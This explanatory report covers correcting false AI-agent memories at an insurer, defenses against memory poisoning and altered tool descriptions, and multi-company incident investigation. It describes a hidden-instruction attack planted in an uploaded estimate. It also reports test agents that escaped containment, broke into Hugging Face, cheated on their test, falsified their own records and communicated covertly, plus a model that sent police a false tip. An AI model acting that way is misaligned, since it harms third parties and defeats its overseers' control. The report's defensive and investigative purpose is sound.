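To rerun the decision, the platform gives the agent the claim as originally filed, along with the corrected memory. If the agent now books a plumber, the insurer knows that the claim should never have joined the queue. It can remove the review from the customer's file and recalculate any score that counted it, but it can't undo the eleven-day delay. AEPD's proposed measures include the reversibility of agents' actions, and it would help the insurer to work out before launch which actions it can reverse. For instance, it can't unsend a letter that wrongly denies cover, so it would have to send a correction.

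| Step | Who can carry it out | Who has the legal duty |
|---|---|---|
| Find the false entry and those made from it | Platform and memory vendor | Insurer, under Article 5(1)(d); the platform must assist |
| Establish how the old claim ended | Insurer | Insurer, under Article 5(1)(d) |
| Fix the instruction that produced the error | Platform | Insurer, which has to instruct the platform |
| Withdraw and replace the entries | Platform and memory vendor | Insurer, under Article 16; the suppliers must follow its instructions |
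| Rerun the decision | Platform, with the insurer's claims staff | Insurer, mainly under the policy and insurance law |
| Tell other recipients | Insurer | Insurer, under Article 19 |
| Check the entries after the next summarization | Platform, with a test by the insurer | Insurer, under Article 5(1)(d) |

The insurer has the main duty at every step but can complete only two of those steps alone. The right to rectification in Article 16 of the GDPR is also narrower than what the customer wants. It covers data but doesn't expressly require a company to reconsider a decision based on that data.

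### Finding what came from the error

The platform could find the second summary and the profile entry because both belong to the same customer. If the agent had also used her case in a general note for claims staff about repeat claimants, that note would be harder to find. With a *provenance link*, which records that the agent made one entry from another, the platform could find the note without guessing its wording.

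*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six existing memory systems without such tracking by correcting source records and counting how many of the affected items the agent could still use. On one benchmark, made from records of agents using tools, the share ranged from 76.5 to 88.9 percent. The paper's own method follows the links, withdraws every item it reaches, and returns an item to use only after rebuilding and checking it. It is designed to leave no affected item in use if the links are complete. After corrections on the same benchmark, the method returned 45.1 percent of the candidates for rebuilding to use. Attempting every repair returned 48.8 percent, but the method chose which repairs to attempt and needed only 57 percent of the resources. The candidates it did not return stayed out of use, so an agent can have considerably less information available after a correction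 than before.

How much a correction disturbs depends on what counts as a source. The cautious rule is to link a new entry to everything in the model's context at the time, since any of it could have influenced the wording. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, studied this rule for deletion, but the same links show what a correction affects. If a share *p* of all messages turns out to be bad, and an entry depends on *f* messages, the probability that the entry escapes is about

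(1 − *p*)^*f*

If 1 percent of messages are bad, an entry that depends on four messages has a 96 percent chance of being unaffected. For an entry that depends on 100 messages, the chance is 37 percent. The measurements fit this pattern. Removing 1 percent of messages invalidated 73.0 percent of derived entries when the model summarized whole sessions and also read earlier summaries, and 3.8 percent when it extracted facts from four messages at a time.

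Rebuilding the lost entries from the remaining messages restored the quality of the agent's answers and took one model call per affected session. Ameur and colleagues also tried linking each entry only to the three context items closest to it in meaning. This invalidated far fewer entries, but information about 13 of 71 planted secrets remained when the model summarized whole sessions. For the insurer, writing memories from short stretches of conversation is the better way to save money because it keeps the cautious rule.

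Following the links is fairly quick. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, a 2026 paper on memory that several agents share, describes a test in which tracing an entry back through four steps took a median of about 1.2 seconds. But all the links in that test were on one service. In the insurer's chain, a search might stop at the first company that doesn't record links or won't disclose them.

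A link shows that an entry may be wrong, but somebody still has to check, because the entry can have other sound evidence behind it. *When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?* (2026) therefore treats a link as a signal for review. In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) let an affected step or entry stand if at least one of its sources is unaffected by the error. They acknowledge that this check is lenient, since the sound source may support only part of the content. The customer's profile entry would probably pass, because it also draws on her new conversation, in which she said nothing false. The claims handler should reject it anyway, since only the false refusal gave anyone a reason to check her history.

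### Keeping the error from coming back

Once the platform knows which entries to replace, it still needs the right replacements. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MemShift*, measure these two abilities separately. They use values that depend on a person's own definition, such as "important contacts", meaning anyone the person has met a certain number of times in recent weeks. After a change, the share of affected values that the memory gets right is

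(1 − *m*)*r* + *ma*

where *m* is the share of changes it missed, *r* is how often a new value is right, and *a* is how often the remaining values are right anyway. A memory that misses nothing has *m* = 0, so its score is simply *r*. For definition-based values, *r* was at most 25 percent when any of four openly available models worked out the new value. Calculating the value exactly from the records gave at least 91 percent. When a model wrote a small program to do the calculation, this closed most of the gap.

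The claims system records whether this customer has had a claim refused, so the platform should query that system. Asking the model to reread the old conversation would repeat the step that went wrong two years ago.

A correction may also not last. In an example from *KEEPER* (2026), an agent's memory listed the wrong room as its location. One update corrected the location, and a later update made it wrong again. Wang and colleagues measured how often repairs fail after first working. Their method fixed 85.3 percent of 150 test cases, but 26.6 percent of the fixed cases failed again when they repeated the user's last request with the repaired memory. Rerunning most of the agent's earlier steps reduced this to 7.1 percent but took about 24 model calls per case instead of 5.7, which is still practical for the insurer when a customer has a hole in her ceiling.

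*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) finds that repeatedly rewriting a memory can eventually make it worse than having no memory, and recommends keeping the original episodes as evidence. An independent record also limits the damage if an error returns. In the *MemDoctor* (2026) experiments, planted distortions raised an agent's failure rate by 68 percentage points when it had no other evidence, but by only 10 points when other records or images supported the right answer.

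So the platform should trigger its summarization and nightly jobs once, then compare all three entries with the claims system. The insurer should repeat the comparison after the customer's next real conversation, when the model will write about her again.

### When another company controls the source

Suppose the false statement had come from the booking firm. The plumber rang the wrong bell, nobody answered, and the firm recorded "customer refused access". The agent fetched the record through the tool server, and the platform stored it in memory.

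The insurer has to correct its own copy, because Article 5(1)(d) applies wherever the data came from. It can't change the firm's record, since the firm is a separate controller. The customer can ask the firm to correct it, and if the firm agrees, Article 19 requires it to tell the insurer, as a recipient of the data. If the firm refuses, she can complain to the regulator or go to court. The insurer can help by sending the firm the evidence, perhaps a photograph of the building's doorbells, without the rest of her file.

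Until the firm corrects its record, the agent's next call to the tool server may bring the error back, much as a routine update restored the Telenet customer's directory listing in *Proximus*. The insurer therefore needs an *override*, a short record tied to the visit's handle that makes the platform disregard the statement whenever the server returns it. Staff should remove the override once the firm has made the correction, or it could block a true statement later. The insurer can also ask for a contract term requiring the firm to answer correction requests within a few days.

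### Disputed facts and opinions

The old claim was easy to correct because the customer's account matched the record in the claims system. But suppose a surveyor inspects the ceiling and writes that the damage "probably built up over several months". The policy covers only sudden leaks, and the customer insists that the ceiling was dry a week earlier. The insurer can't look up who is right. Replacing the surveyor's opinion with the customer's account would falsify the report. But if the insurer changed nothing, the platform might shorten the opinion to "gradual damage", and the agent would treat it as a fact.

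A better entry names the surveyor, keeps the word "probably", gives the date and adds that the customer disputes the opinion. She can have her own statement added if the record is incomplete without it. Under Article 18, she can also have data she contests as inaccurate restricted while the controller checks it. The agent shouldn't use that data to decide her claim during that time.

*PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a separate project, describes a memory that can represent some of this. Each entry keeps its original text and has one of four states: active, needs verification, historical only, or superseded. When new evidence replaces an entry, the system marks it as superseded and changes the state of entries that depend on it. In a test with 300 questions, the system gave 3 wrong answers, compared with 11 when the researchers switched off the changes to dependent entries. This difference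 was too small to rule out chance, and the researchers had supplied the links between entries themselves.

The design suits records that were once true. If the customer moves house, her old address is out of date but still correct for last year's claim. The design suits disputes less well, because an entry that needs verification can still reach the model, though ranked lower. The insurer therefore needs a rule for what the agent may do with a contested entry. Sending every such claim to manual review would put the customer back in a queue because of an unproven statement. It would be fairer to let the agent book the emergency repair and have a claims handler decide who pays.

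### Deliberate tampering

An attacker may also plant a false entry, and doesn't need access to the memory store if the agent reads outside documents. For example, a repair estimate could contain hidden instructions to remember that a certain contractor's invoices need no checking. The entry would have no effect until months later, when that contractor sends an invoice and the agent retrieves the entry.

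In June 2026, Microsoft described how Microsoft 365 Copilot, its office assistant, defends against such attacks. Before Copilot saves a memory, classifiers look for hidden instructions and remove them. When a user explicitly asks Copilot to save something, another check compares the action with what the user wanted. Copilot also records memory updates in the customer organization's audit logs, so security staff can search for unusual changes. Microsoft gives no figures for how many attacks these checks stop.

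It also sets out five design principles. Software should establish the user's intent and the source of information before saving it. Fixed controls outside the model should decide who can read which memories, because instructions to a model are not a reliable barrier. When the agent fetches an entry, it should check the entry again for relevance, age and tampering. Security teams need a full history of changes, and users need to be able to review, edit and delete what the system stores.

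For the insurer, the principle about sources matters most. If the platform labels the contractor's entry "from an uploaded document", a fixed rule can prevent any entry with that label from affecting payments, even if the classifier misses the hidden text. The rule would not have helped with the false refusal, which came from the platform's own model.

Cleaning up after an attack takes a wider search than correcting an honest mistake. Whoever planted one entry may have planted others, so the platform should withdraw everything that came from the same document or account, then restore what proves harmless. It should keep copies of the withdrawn entries where the agent can't reach them, because investigators will want to see the original wording.

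### Tool descriptions that change after approval

The booking firm can change the agent's behavior by editing a tool's description, without touching any customer's record. Suppose the insurer approved the `create_visit` tool when its description read "Books a plumber". A month later, the firm changes the description to "Books a plumber for emergencies", perhaps to reduce trivial calls. The agent stops booking visits for slow leaks, although nobody at the insurer has changed anything. An attacker who got into the firm's server could also edit the description to make the agent send out more customer data than it should.

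With *version pinning*, the platform saves a tool's name, description and list of inputs when the tool is approved, along with a hash of them. Each time it fetches the list of tools, it compares the hashes. If they differ, it doesn't use the new version until somebody has compared the two texts and approved the change. A reviewer could approve a corrected spelling in seconds, but a new input for personal data should go to the insurer, because it changes what the firm receives.

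Pinning covers only the description's text, so the hash will still match if the firm rewrites the program behind it. If the firm agrees to cancel test bookings, the platform can catch some of these changes by regularly booking a visit for an invented customer and comparing the results.

Caching causes a different problem, because the platform can keep using an old tool description after the firm has fixed it. Model Context Protocol servers specify how long their tool lists can be reused with a value in milliseconds called `ttlMs`. If the firm sets it to 86,400,000 (24 hours) and the platform fetches the list at 9:00, the model may receive a harmful description until 9:00 the next morning, even if the firm corrects it at 10:00. Documents that a server supplies carry the same value, so the platform can also keep using a page of instructions after it has been withdrawn.

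A shorter lifetime narrows this gap but means more requests. The July revision also lets a client opt in to notices of changes. The Model Context Protocol maintainers' announcement describes neither version pinning nor renewed approval, so the platform has to arrange both.

Pinning can delay a fix further, because even with a fresh list, the platform will hold back the corrected description until somebody approves it. Over a weekend, that could take longer than the cache takes to expire. The insurer should agree on an urgent procedure with the platform and the booking firm, in which the booking firm phones or emails a named person at the platform, who switches off the tool, discards the saved list and reviews the new text. While the tool is off, claims staff book plumbers by phone.

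## Investigating an incident that involves several organizations

Correcting one customer's record doesn't show whether other customers have the same problem. Suppose the insurer searches its agent's memory and finds 60 more policyholders whose withdrawn claims are stored as refusals. Then a second insurer on the same platform finds similar errors. The companies in the chain now have to work out together what went wrong, although each has only part of the evidence and any of them could sue another.

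An investigation has a natural order: preserve records at every organization, name a lead, fix a common timeline, test explanations, notify the people affected, and publish the findings. Legal deadlines can force a first notice before anyone has tested an explanation, so notification often happens in stages. In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the agencies ask developers to preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause, write a report and strengthen controls before restarting. That guidance is mainly for a developer examining its own systems. Aviation, cloud security and an incident at OpenAI last summer offer more lessons for cases where several companies hold the evidence.

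### Preserving records at every company

In spring 2023, intruders began reading email in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud mail service. They got into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and industry experts, linked the intruders to the Chinese state in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

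The State Department discovered the intrusion on 15 June and told Microsoft the next day. The department's security staff had written their own alert for a log that records access to individual mail items. Microsoft supplied that log only with a more expensive license, which the department happened to have bought. Customers on cheaper licenses couldn't have spotted the intrusion this way or used the log afterwards to check which messages the intruders had read.

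The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. It recommended that cloud providers include such logs at no extra charge. Microsoft had already announced in July 2023 that it would add more of them to its standard service, and it extended the standard retention period from 90 to 180 days.

The insurer should send a preservation notice to every supplier on the day it finds the pattern, before it asks who is at fault. The notice should give the dates and trace identifiers. The retrieval vendor has to act first because it keeps its search log for only seven days. The platform should suspend the nightly job that combines summaries, because that job could overwrite evidence. The insurer also needs to ask whether any supplier keeps certain logs only for clients who pay more, ideally before signing a contract, because a supplier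 can't later produce logs it never kept.

### A lead investigator and the party system

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents and some serious accidents on roads, railways and water. It has only about 400 employees and can't know every engine and flight computer as well as the manufacturer does, so it brings the companies into the investigation as *parties*.

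An investigator-in-charge from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) leads the work. The investigator can admit as parties organizations whose employees, activities or products were involved in the accident, if they can supply qualified technical staff. After an airliner crash, these are typically the airline, the makers of the aircraft and engines, and the pilots' union. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates the industry, is entitled to take part. The parties' specialists work in groups, for instance on the engines or the flight recorders, each led by an NTSB employee. The parties help collect the facts and can submit proposed findings, but only NTSB staff write the analysis, and the agency's board members decide the probable cause.

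A party can't send anyone who holds a legal position or who represents claimants or insurers. Such people would have a reason to collect evidence for one side of a lawsuit, and engineers might speak less freely in front of them. Party representatives also sign a statement that they aren't taking part to prepare for litigation, and they may not release information from the investigation without approval. In April 2018, the NTSB removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, for publishing such information. (Tesla said that it had withdrawn.)

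The NTSB determines causes and leaves liability to the courts. Under US law, nobody can use the board's report, including its finding of probable cause, as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Courts can admit the investigators' factual reports, so an injured person still has access to measurements and recordings.

The weakness of the NTSB's party system is that the companies best able to explain an accident are often the ones that will have to pay for it. RAND reviewed the board's methods in the late 1990s, warned about this conflict of interest, and advised the board to draw more on outside experts. The system also excludes victims' families, while letting a likely defendant's engineers take part.

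No agency with the NTSB's powers will investigate false memories at a home insurer, so the companies have to agree on a lead investigator. The insurer could lead because it has the contract with the platform, but its own rule about past refusals helped cause the delays. An outside investigator, named in the contracts before any incident and paid jointly by the companies, would be more credible. Each company would send an engineer who knows its part of the system. The insurer could take part as the agent's operator, but its legal department would stay out of the technical group.

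A private agreement can't give the findings the same protection in court. After the Capital One theft, the security firm Mandiant wrote a report on the cause, and the bank argued that the report was confidential because its lawyers had commissioned it for litigation. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to give it to the customers who were suing. The six companies should therefore expect that a claimant may read whatever their engineers write down.

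### One timeline from separate records

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to cheat on the test, and they also falsified some of their own records. The evidence was spread across several organizations.

| Organization | What it could contribute |
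|---|---|
| Hugging Face | More than 17,000 logged events from the intrusion, and a list of the credentials it had revoked |
| OpenAI | Security alerts, the agents' transcripts, the messages they left for one another, and the models |
| "Organization 1", which OpenAI doesn't name | An account on its service where the agents had stored files |
| Modal, a cloud platform | Confirmation that its own platform had stayed secure when agents misused a customer's application there |
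| JFrog, a software company | Help in reproducing the flaws in its product and checking the repairs |

When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had already informed law enforcement. It knew that an AI agent system had carried out the attack, but not which model the system used. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether its data were affected.

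The two inquiries came together on 20 July, a day after OpenAI started investigating an alert in its own research systems. OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files preserved from the account at Organization 1 and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face had already revoked two of them in response to the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) points out that OpenAI learned of its responsibility through what began as a routine request for help.

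Neither company could have made the connection from its own logs. They had no common trace identifier, but they were able to match their records by comparing credentials, account names and server names. The insurer and its suppliers could likewise exchange lists of memory entry numbers, handles and request times before anyone proposes an explanation.

Here is the order of events, with most dates from OpenAI's technical report.

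| Date (2026) | What people did or learned |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Around this date, an OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After a second alert, OpenAI takes the affected server offline and preserves its storage |
| 6 July | OpenAI tells JFrog about a flaw in its software |
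| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | The agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the intrusion to its agents and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |
| 28 July | OpenAI reports that agents also used four accounts on four other services |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |

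Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that roughly ten days passed between the intrusion and OpenAI's confirmation, the last four of them after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion. The owners of the other accounts may have waited longer for notice. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it would continue to notify service owners directly, but gave no dates for the individual notices.

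The delay inside OpenAI was even longer. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders handling the 5 July incident didn't know about the agents' message board or understand its significance, although a team had seen such activity in late May and on-call staff had linked the June alert to it. An investigation lead has to collect records from departments within one company as carefully as from separate companies.

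Where a timeline starts can influence who appears responsible. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) use a timeline that covers 64 days of warnings and management decisions, from 26 May to 29 July, when OpenAI found and shut down one last version of the models. They argue that an inquiry that starts with the model's behavior risks building the company's defense for it. Starting on 8 July, when the agents got onto the internet again, would make the incident look much more like a sudden escape. The insurer's timeline should likewise start when the platform wrote its instruction for summaries, not when the first claim entered the queue.

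According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), even the transcripts in OpenAI's records showed only roughly when each agent started and stopped, and not when it took each action. The investigators estimated the missing times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved for them.

Investigators also need tools they can use under pressure. Hugging Face tried to analyze its logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It switched to a freely available model on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model itself also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. The insurer has another reason to run its own model, since it might otherwise send the evidence to the model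 company it is investigating.

### Testing explanations

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat behind the wheel. The NTSB's November 2019 report on the crash shows how the agency's method works when software has made many of the decisions.

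The car's data showed that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and it restarted its prediction of her path with each change. Uber's engineers hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. Video from inside the car showed the operator looking down toward her phone for much of the drive.

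Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. To find out whether that braking would have made a difference, Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. In 17 of them the car would have avoided her, and in the other three it would have hit her at less than 10 miles an hour. Volvo stood to benefit from that result, but others could check the inputs against the recorded data.

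The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also cited Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, poor supervision of operators and failure to guard against their growing inattention, and attributed all three to a weak safety culture. The other factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of such tests. An investigator who examined only the software's mistake would have missed most of these factors.

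Liability was handled separately. Uber settled with relatives within two weeks. In 2019, a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Microsoft's handling of the Exchange Online case shows the risk of publishing an untested explanation. The intruders had used a stolen signing key. In September 2023, Microsoft said that a crashing program had accidentally saved the key to a file, which the intruders later found. The Cyber Safety Review Board learned that Microsoft had never found a file containing the key. Microsoft corrected its account only in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it. The board couldn't determine how the intruders had obtained the key.

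The explanation in the OpenAI inquiry also changed as more evidence came in. In its first post, OpenAI described the intrusion as an attempt to obtain the test's solutions. Five weeks later, METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

The insurer and its suppliers have at least three possible explanations for the false summaries: a poor instruction from the platform, a new version of the model, and something particular to the first insurer's claims. Suppose the platform changed its instruction in March and the model company replaced the model in May. If the false summaries begin in March, the new model can't have started them. If the second insurer's agent makes the same mistake, the first insurer's wording is an unlikely cause. Both tests can be done without access to the model, but they require dates from companies that might prefer another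 explanation. The lead should therefore write down what each explanation predicts before anyone sees the counts of false summaries.

### Revoking access and telling customers

Stopping the harm is more urgent than finding the cause. In August 2025, intruders used Drift, a website chat agent owned by the sales software firm Salesloft, to access the data of hundreds of its client companies. Drift needed access to each client's other systems to pass on what visitors said, especially the customer databases that many kept with Salesforce. Each client had granted this access by issuing a *token*, a long string that lets one program access another without a password.

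Mandiant, which Salesloft hired, found that an intruder had been inside Salesloft's account at the code-hosting service GitHub between March and June. The intruder then got into Drift's cloud systems, took the tokens, and from 8 August used them to copy data from clients' Salesforce accounts. Google's threat researchers said more than 700 organizations were potentially affected. Strong passwords did not protect clients, because the tokens gave access without a password.

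| Date (2025) | Days since the copying began | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 8 August | 0 | The intruder starts to copy data |
| 20 August | 12 | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's tokens for Salesforce |
| 23 August | 15 | The two companies notify Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure firm and client |
| 26 August | 18 | Google publishes a description of the attack |
| 28 August | 20 | Google warns that tokens for other services are at risk too |
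| 2 September | 25 | Cloudflare notifies its own customers |
| 5 September | 28 | Salesloft takes Drift offline |

Salesloft and Salesforce each reported detecting suspicious activity, but their notices do not make clear whose alert came first. Salesloft could have cut off the access because its product used the tokens, Salesforce because its systems accepted them, and each client by disconnecting Drift in its own settings. The clients could have done this in minutes on the first day, but they did not know they needed to.

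The first revocation was also incomplete because it did not cover Drift's tokens for other services. The intruder had used some of those on 9 August to read email in a few Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and advised clients to treat every token connected to Drift as stolen. That warning came eight days after the Salesforce tokens had stopped working.

The theft also affected Cloudflare's customers, who had sometimes pasted passwords and keys into support requests that Cloudflare stored in Salesforce. Cloudflare searched the stolen text, found 104 of its own access tokens and replaced them all. Its customers had to look for their own secrets and could not start until day 25.

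The insurer's agent also needs tokens, for example to read the claims system or book visits. On the first day of an incident, a list of all these tokens would be more useful than a long incident plan. The list would show which system each token opens and who can revoke it, with a telephone number for each person. The insurer's staff could practice disconnecting the platform on a quiet Sunday morning and time how long it takes.

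### Notification deadlines along a chain

EU law sets several deadlines for reporting incidents. They apply to different companies and start at different moments.

| Rule | Who has to tell whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33(1) | Controller to data protection authority | 72 hours after becoming aware of a personal data breach, where feasible |
| GDPR, Article 33(2) | Processor to controller | "Without undue delay" after becoming aware |
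| DORA, Article 19 and its detailed rules | Financial firm to its supervisor | 4 hours after classifying an incident as major, and normally at most 24 hours after becoming aware of it; an update within a further 72 hours; a final report a month after the update |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system to the national authority | 15 days after becoming aware of a serious incident; 10 days after a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

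The GDPR deadline doesn't apply if the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk to them is high, Article 34 requires the controller to tell them as well. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would allow 96 hours and require a report to the authority only when the risk is high.

Article 73 will have little practical effect before December 2027. It requires the provider to investigate the incident and, until it has informed the authorities, not to alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. If the agent were high-risk, a platform that rewrote its summary instruction overnight without keeping a copy of the old one could break that rule, even if it meant well.

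The false summaries would probably trigger none of these deadlines. The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security, but here the software produced a false sentence while working as its operators had set it up. Sixty-one slow claims are unlikely to amount to a major incident under DORA, and the claims agent probably isn't high-risk under the AI Act. The insurer should still set its own deadline for writing to the customers, because it has to correct their records and some of them may be waiting for a plumber.

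A theft would be different. Suppose an intruder copies the memory store from the cloud company that the memory vendor rents from. The news has to pass from the cloud company to the memory vendor, then to the platform, and then to the insurer. The EDPB considers a controller aware of a breach once its processor has informed it, so the 72 hours start only at the end of the chain. If *k* companies each take *d* hours to pass the news on, the authority may not hear about the theft until

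*kd* + 72

hours after the cloud company noticed it. With three companies that each take three days to confirm the facts, this comes to 288 hours, or 12 days. It is quite possible that none of them has broken the law, depending on what counts as undue delay. A contract term of 24 hours for each link would reduce the total to six days. If the cloud company had to tell everyone in the chain directly within 24 hours, the total would be four.

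A time limit that starts when somebody notices an incident does not limit the delay before that, which can be longer than everything that follows. Hoefer describes a model being tested at Anthropic that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and informed the police in early October. At Salesloft, the intruder had been in the GitHub account for about five months before anybody revoked a token.

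A short deadline can also force the insurer to give notice before it knows whether the thief copied 50 records or 50,000, and a wrong number can alarm people or falsely reassure them. For this reason, the GDPR lets a controller supply the information in phases. In a first notice, the company should state what it knows, what it has yet to find out and when it will write again.

### What the outside investigators could see

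The most detailed public account by outsiders of the OpenAI incident came from two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks. They worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits in July and August. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyze the data.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions in advance, mainly about which models took part, what instructions they had and how they behaved. OpenAI added one of the seven and set the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first warnings in May and the later break-ins on OpenAI's own systems. The questions didn't cover how well the safeguards worked, how far the damage went or whether OpenAI had handled its own investigation properly.

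The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems, but they could ask for data, and OpenAI supplied more several times. They could not use the model responsible for about 95 percent of the agents, because OpenAI had cut off access to it. They spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. METR could describe the terms of its work freely, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR states that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to METR's conclusions.

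The original plan was a single two-day visit. On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, they received 1,196 from a broader search. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, quote Redwood's investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, as writing that their understanding "shifted greatly" on the last visit. If the inquiry had ended as planned, readers would have had no way to know that the published account was noticeably different from the one a longer inquiry would have produced.

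METR also tested whether the larger collection was complete. It took 100 random messages between agents and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. From this, it estimated that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90 percent of it. The insurer's lead could run the same check by drawing 100 entries from the memory vendor's store and looking for the matching writes in the platform's log.

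Agents had falsified entries in over 7 percent of the transcripts, apparently all as small experiments. To catch subtler falsification, investigators would need a second record from a system the agent can't influence. The three investigators also had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, to analyze it. They caught it making errors and can't rule out that it misled them.

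Both reports left several questions open. The investigators couldn't rule out that agents had edited the messages on 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied them. Their remit didn't cover how the behavior had arisen in training, or whether the agents had used the same message board to attack other targets. OpenAI's own report addressed some of these points, but METR hadn't seen it before publication and didn't check it. OpenAI's security inquiry followed a more usual corporate pattern, with outside lawyers taking part and the security firm CrowdStrike among the experts retained to assist them.

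### A standing investigator or voluntary reports

Jackson and Ford credit OpenAI with inviting respected outsiders, but object that the company decided who investigated and what they saw. METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with AI companies, that its staff worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this worry affected judgment calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with legal powers wouldn't need to weigh what it publishes against the chance of future invitations.

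Those powers matter more when several organizations hold the evidence. METR's agreement was with OpenAI, so it gave the investigators no right to records at Hugging Face, Modal or Organization 1. In the insurer's chain, even a highly skilled investigator invited by the platform would depend on the retrieval vendor's voluntary cooperation.

Existing reporting rules don't guarantee an independent investigation. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the think tank GovAI, California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation. GovAI recommends requiring one for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and specifying which data developers must preserve. The Decoder reports that METR similarly wants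 companies to log such incidents systematically and independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations.

The idea of treating AI like aviation is older than the incident. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) grouped the development of the most advanced AI with aviation, civilian nuclear power and some biological research, and argued for a legally required reporting regime. *'Urgency Is Real'* (Common Dreams, September 2026) reported that experts were calling for a new federal investigative agency.

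The voluntary inquiry's one great advantage was speed. METR published 44 days after the intrusion at Hugging Face ended, whereas the NTSB took 20 months to report on the Tempe crash. A model developer may release several new models in 20 months, so findings about the old ones could arrive too late to be much use. The NTSB reduces this problem by publishing preliminary facts within weeks and issuing urgent recommendations before it finishes, and an AI investigator could do the same.

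Getting candid accounts is a more serious difficulty. A full account of what engineers knew and when helps to prevent the next incident, but Hoefer observes that it is just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries into the OpenAI incident by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. The Senate inquiry began with 16 questions from Senator Josh Hawley, which OpenAI had to answer by 1 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). Such inquiries give other companies a reason to write less down. GovAI suggests trying out safe harbors, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and openly.

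The NTSB's arrangement is probably a better model than broad immunity, because it keeps the board's conclusions out of damages suits but leaves the facts available to the people who were harmed. Nguyen and colleagues would have good reason to object to any broader protection, since they regard the OpenAI incident as a series of ordinary failures for which enforcers can hold a company accountable.

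An investigator also needs a secure legal basis, which the Cyber Safety Review Board lacked. The board existed under an executive order, couldn't compel testimony or documents, and relied on Microsoft's cooperation. It still produced a harsh report and got Microsoft to correct a false explanation. But in January 2025, while the board was examining Chinese intrusions into US telephone companies, the Department of Homeland Security ended the memberships of all its advisory committees, including the board. A department can't dissolve the NTSB on its own authority, because a statute established it.

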